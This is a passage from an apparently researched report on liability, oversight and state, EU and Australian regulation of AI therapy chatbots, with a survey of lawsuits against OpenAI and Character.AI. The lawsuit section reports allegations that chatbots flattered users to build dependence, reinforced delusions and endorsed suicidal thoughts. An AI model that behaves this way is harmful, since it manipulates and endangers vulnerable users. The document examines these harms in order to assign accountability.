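One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many people blamed the operators, but a light in the control room had misled them. The light showed that a signal had gone out to close a valve, but the valve was stuck open. Similarly, a therapist who sees no alerts in her portal may think her patient is safe, when all it shows is that the safety model raised no alarm.

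Elish's objection applies strongly to the therapist in the example, but much less to one who approves a summary without opening the transcript, because the second therapist had the evidence and the power to reject the summary. Her employer still shares the responsibility if it left her no time to read the transcript. Provider groups told the FDA that developers should be accountable for these devices. That would be fair for software faults, but it shouldn't excuse a clinician who ignored a clear warning.

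Roca and colleagues ask how much a clinician may reasonably rely on an algorithm and how to document its part in a decision. The common rule leaves both questions open. Until professional bodies answer them, a therapist can't know in advance whether reading alerts but not transcripts meets the standard of care.

### Matching responsibility to control

One way to avoid blaming clinicians for failures they could not control is to give a named clinician the power to stop the system. England's safety standards for health software already require a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician who oversees risk assessment. But if the clinician needs the product team's permission to switch off a chatbot at 2 a.m., the operator has given them the blame without the power to prevent harm. The operator should record every request to stop the system and who refused it.

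Courts can also divide liability. Suppose a court awards the injured man $2 million and puts 70% of the fault on the operator, 20% on the supplier and 10% on the therapist. The operator goes bankrupt. If each party owes only its own share, he receives $600,000. Under joint liability, he could collect the full amount from the supplier, which would give suppliers a reason to check how operators use their models. But he could also collect it from the therapist or her insurer, although she was only 10% at fault. A fair rule would make the companies jointly liable and limit an individual clinician to her own share.

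Insurance could pay harmed patients even when a small operator can't. An insurer might also charge less if someone answers alerts at night, which would reward a safeguard the law doesn't require. But a therapist's malpractice policy generally covers her own professional work, which may not include another company's chatbot. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general business policies, so an operator has to check that its policy covers psychological injury and suicide linked to the software. Insurers will find this risk hard to price because serious events are rare and companies publish little about them.

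Assigning responsibility requires records. In the example, a good log would include the message, the score, the model version, the threshold and the absence of an alert. An investigator could use it to clear the therapist and trace the failure to the detector. The operator usually holds the log and has the most to lose from disclosing it, but courts can force disclosure. In a stalking case, a judge kept a user's ChatGPT account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiff's lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order also shows that a supplier can suspend an account and retrieve its history, which a therapist cannot do. If an operator deletes conversations after 30 days, the records may be gone before a patient finds a lawyer.

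A more ambitious idea is to license the AI system itself. Roca and colleagues report that US legal scholars are debating whether to regulate therapy chatbots more like licensed telehealth professionals, medical devices or wellness products. A licence could limit a chatbot to certain conditions, require a period of supervised practice and lapse when the supplier changes the model. A regulator could then withdraw an unsafe system from every user at once.

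The threat of losing a licence gives a therapist a reason to be careful, but it can't deter a chatbot, so the penalty has to affect the company behind it. Revoking the chatbot's licence would do that only if the company couldn't relaunch nearly the same model under another name. Licensing also wouldn't compensate a patient who was harmed, so it can't replace liability.

### Illinois, Nevada, Utah and New York

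US states have chosen quite different rules:

| State | Who may offer AI therapy | Clinician's part | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and AI may not conduct it | Approve any treatment plan or recommendation that AI generates | $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada | Nobody may offer a system specifically programmed to provide it | Limit AI to administrative work and check its output | $15,000 per violation |
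| Utah | Companies may, with disclosures and limits on data use | Involvement in development and review is one condition of a legal defence | $2,500 per violation |
| New York | Its companion-chatbot laws don't settle this | None required by those laws | $15,000 per day under the 2025 law |

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, lets professionals use AI for scheduling, billing and notes. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions or engage clients in therapeutic communication, which includes offering empathy in response to distress. The professional keeps "full responsibility" for the system's interactions, outputs and use of data. Holding the professional responsible is fair for notes she can check, but she has little control over what a software company does with the data.

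The Act also bars professionals from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states". Read literally, this ban could stop a therapist from using a safety model that detects suicidal thoughts, even though the Act is meant to protect patients. Its definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so its effect on psychiatrists is unclear.

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars companies from suggesting that their AI can provide professional mental-health care. It also bars clinicians from using AI in providing care directly to a patient, and the licensing board can discipline those who do for unprofessional conduct. Even for permitted tasks such as session notes, clinicians must independently review the AI's output for accuracy.

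NASW-NV's *AI regulation in Nevada*, from the state's social workers' association, welcomes Nevada's law as a stand against platforms that offer "therapy" without credentials or oversight. Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* objects that the law could deny residents safe and effective treatment. There is still little evidence for such treatment. But neither Nevada's law nor the Illinois Act has a research exception like Vermont's, so a supervised trial such as Therabot's could be unlawful in both states.

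Utah allows these products and tries to influence how companies run them. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) offer a defence to a company that writes a safety policy, files it with the state and follows it. The policy has to explain, among other things, how the company:

- involves licensed therapists in development and review;
- tests, before release and regularly afterwards, that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist;
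- responds in real time to an acute risk of physical harm;
- lets users report harmful interactions;
- puts users' mental health and safety before engagement or profit.

The company must also keep documentation of the foundation models and training data it used, but a small operator may be unable to get this information from its supplier. The testing requirement is also demanding because it calls for a comparison with human therapists.

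This defence applies only to actions under Utah's professional-licensing law, so it wouldn't prevent an injured patient from suing for negligence. A company also loses the defence if it breaks the policy it filed, for example by promising a real-time response when nobody was on duty. The law's definition of generative AI covers systems with "limited or no human oversight", so a service in which a clinician approves every reply may fall outside it.

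New York's laws regulate AI companions rather than therapy. Under its 2025 crisis-protocol law, published as New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law in October 2026 that goes further for minors. It prohibits 12 categories of features, including pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The second law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require companies to verify users' ages.

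*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that penalties under the law could include damages, destroying data and shutting the chatbot down. A California law passed in September 2026 requires developers to assess their chatbots' risks to children and submit to an independent audit. An audit could reveal a weak detector before anyone is hurt, whereas the Illinois and Nevada laws mostly determine whether the product should have been offered at all.

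The outcome for the man in the example would depend on the state. If his coach counts as therapy, Illinois could fine the operator, and Nevada could fine the operator and discipline the therapist who recommended it. Neither fine would go to him. In Utah, the operator would have to show that it had followed its policy. New York's crisis-protocol law would apply only if the coach counted as a companion, and even then the operator could argue that its detector was a reasonable effort, although it failed.

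### European and Australian rules

The European Union's AI Act (2024) divides the duty of oversight between the company that develops a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. A therapy chatbot would usually be high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside body's assessment before sale. The developer must design it so that a person can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. The organisation that uses it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. An organisation that builds the chatbot it uses could have both sets of duties.

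The requirement for authority addresses part of Elish's objection, because an organisation can't meet it by giving a powerless employee a title. However, these duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The Act set August 2027 as their start date, and the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them until August 2028 at the latest. Model suppliers must already tell companies that build on their models about the models' capabilities and limits.

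The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was negligent. Compensation can cover medically recognised psychological damage. The supplier of a defective component, such as a foundation model, can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, which would help someone who can't see how a detector scored their message.

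In Britain, several regulators each cover part of digital mental health. Roca and colleagues cite a parliamentary briefing that found gaps in responsibility for the safety and effectiveness of digital tools once they enter routine care.

Williams and colleagues report that Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration requires the companies behind general-purpose models to prevent medical use or show that it is safe. This puts more of the burden on those companies and addresses the use of ordinary chatbots for therapy more directly than the Illinois or Nevada law does.

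The position will be hard to apply. A woman who tells a chatbot that her husband has left and she can't sleep might want company, practical advice or treatment for depression. A company that tried to block all health support could block that conversation entirely. The position, as Williams and colleagues report it, also doesn't make a clinician responsible for overseeing the conversation. Australia's 2021 reforms also exempted some digital mental-health tools that follow established clinical guidelines, so a purpose-built product could face lighter regulation than a general chatbot.

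### Lawsuits against chatbot companies

Courts are now considering what these companies owe to users. The largest group of cases is in San Francisco, where a judge agreed in February 2026 to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge could be appointed, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Coordination lets one judge handle the questions the cases share, but it isn't a finding that OpenAI did anything wrong.

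National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that some plaintiffs in the 12 suits allege psychological harm to themselves, although MLex describes all 12 as wrongful-death suits. These plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT was an unreasonably dangerous product because it reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. The court's order in the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists *Raine v. OpenAI*, brought by the parents of the Californian 16-year-old who died in April 2025. In its *Case Update*, Tech Justice Law Project, which represents plaintiffs, identifies GPT-4o as the product at issue.

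Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count 13 complaints filed on 13 and 14 October alone. Eight came from state attorneys general, four came from private plaintiffs alleging harm, and one was a proposed class action about children's data. Florida had sued in June. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that British Columbia sued in September and that private suits now number in the dozens. Kentucky brought the first state case against a companion-chatbot company, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws RAISE the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*.

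The attorneys general rely mainly on consumer-protection law. Their central claim is that OpenAI promised safety without good grounds, and they cite flattering replies as evidence that it manipulated users and built dependence. This approach lets them challenge cumulative harm without identifying a single fatal message. It also makes marketing claims important, because a service that advertises "24/7 clinical oversight" when nobody sees its alerts until a therapist logs in could face a similar claim.

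In response to the states' lawsuit, OpenAI said it has built protections for children and will keep improving them (Associated Press, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). The states' allegations may all predate the version for teenagers that OpenAI introduced in August 2026, but the states doubt that this version is safer.

OpenAI's defences in other cases concern what it knew and what it could control. In a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In its November 2025 answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, it argued that the teenager had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. By that count, ChatGPT would score well on a test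 that counts crisis referrals, but the family's complaint concerns what else it told him.

An earlier case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, gives plaintiffs some support. A mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used Character.AI. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida ruled that the app could count as a product for claims about its design. She also let a claim proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component, a role close to that of a model supplier. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

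A former technology worker killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. His estate is suing OpenAI in federal court, and his mother's estate is suing in state court. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the federal case can continue, so the two courts may reach different conclusions about the same conversations.

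KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December 2026, describes the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, as one of the parents still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. Even a clear verdict would leave much of the earlier example unresolved, because ChatGPT users have no treating or reviewing clinician whose share of the fault a court would have to decide.

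### Wellness products, contracts and unsupervised chatbots

The man's coach might fall outside several of these laws because of how its operator describes it. Illinois exempts publicly available self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy, and Nevada has a similar exemption for self-help products. An operator could replace "therapy" with "coaching" and argue that neither law applies, even though the software, the man's message and the failure to notice it would be the same.

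Utah's definition is harder for companies to avoid. It covers a chatbot that holds therapy-like conversations if a reasonable person would believe it can provide therapy or help manage a mental-health condition, whatever the company calls it. A coaching chatbot that invites people to discuss their panic attacks would probably qualify. This is the better test, but enforcing it still requires a regulator to review real conversations as well as advertisements.

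Nevada's ban also covers only systems "specifically programmed" to provide care, which leaves out general-purpose chatbots that can do much the same thing. A therapist in Nevada could therefore face discipline for using a monitored AI coach with a patient, while the patient can lawfully discuss the same problems with an unmonitored chatbot. The ban is easiest to enforce against licensed clinicians, and it is least effective when patients use chatbots without one.

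Contracts create another gap between how a model is used and what its supplier accepts responsibility for. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit tailored medical advice unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy required a qualified professional to review certain outputs about therapy and mental health before they reached consumers, but exempted wellness advice, such as tips on sleep and stress. An operator whose chatbot gives therapy without that review may have broken its contract, and the supplier could use this to shift blame to the operator.

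Such terms can improve safety if the supplier enforces them. But if a supplier knows a customer runs a therapy service, accepts its payments for a year and cites the policy only after a death, it has used the policy mainly to protect itself. The contract may determine which company finally pays, if the operator has promised to cover the supplier's losses, but it shouldn't determine whether the patient can sue, because he never signed it. The EU's directive prevents companies from using a contract to exclude their liability to an injured person.

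The widest gap in accountability concerns people who leave a supervised service. Suppose the safety model had recognised the man's message and paused the coach, but he had then opened a general chatbot and come to harm there. The operator could say that its safeguard worked, and the chatbot's company could say that it knew nothing about the alert. His therapist might not learn about either conversation until afterwards. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes an allegation of such harm by a man with bipolar disorder, who says that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

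Automatically sending an alert about a patient in crisis to every chatbot company would be a serious breach of his privacy, so the service that already knows about the danger has to remain responsible. Professional rules forbid therapists from abandoning a patient in crisis and normally require them to arrange other care before ending treatment. Regulators could similarly require an operator that cuts off access during a crisis to keep trying to connect the patient with a person, and to record who accepted responsibility for him and when.
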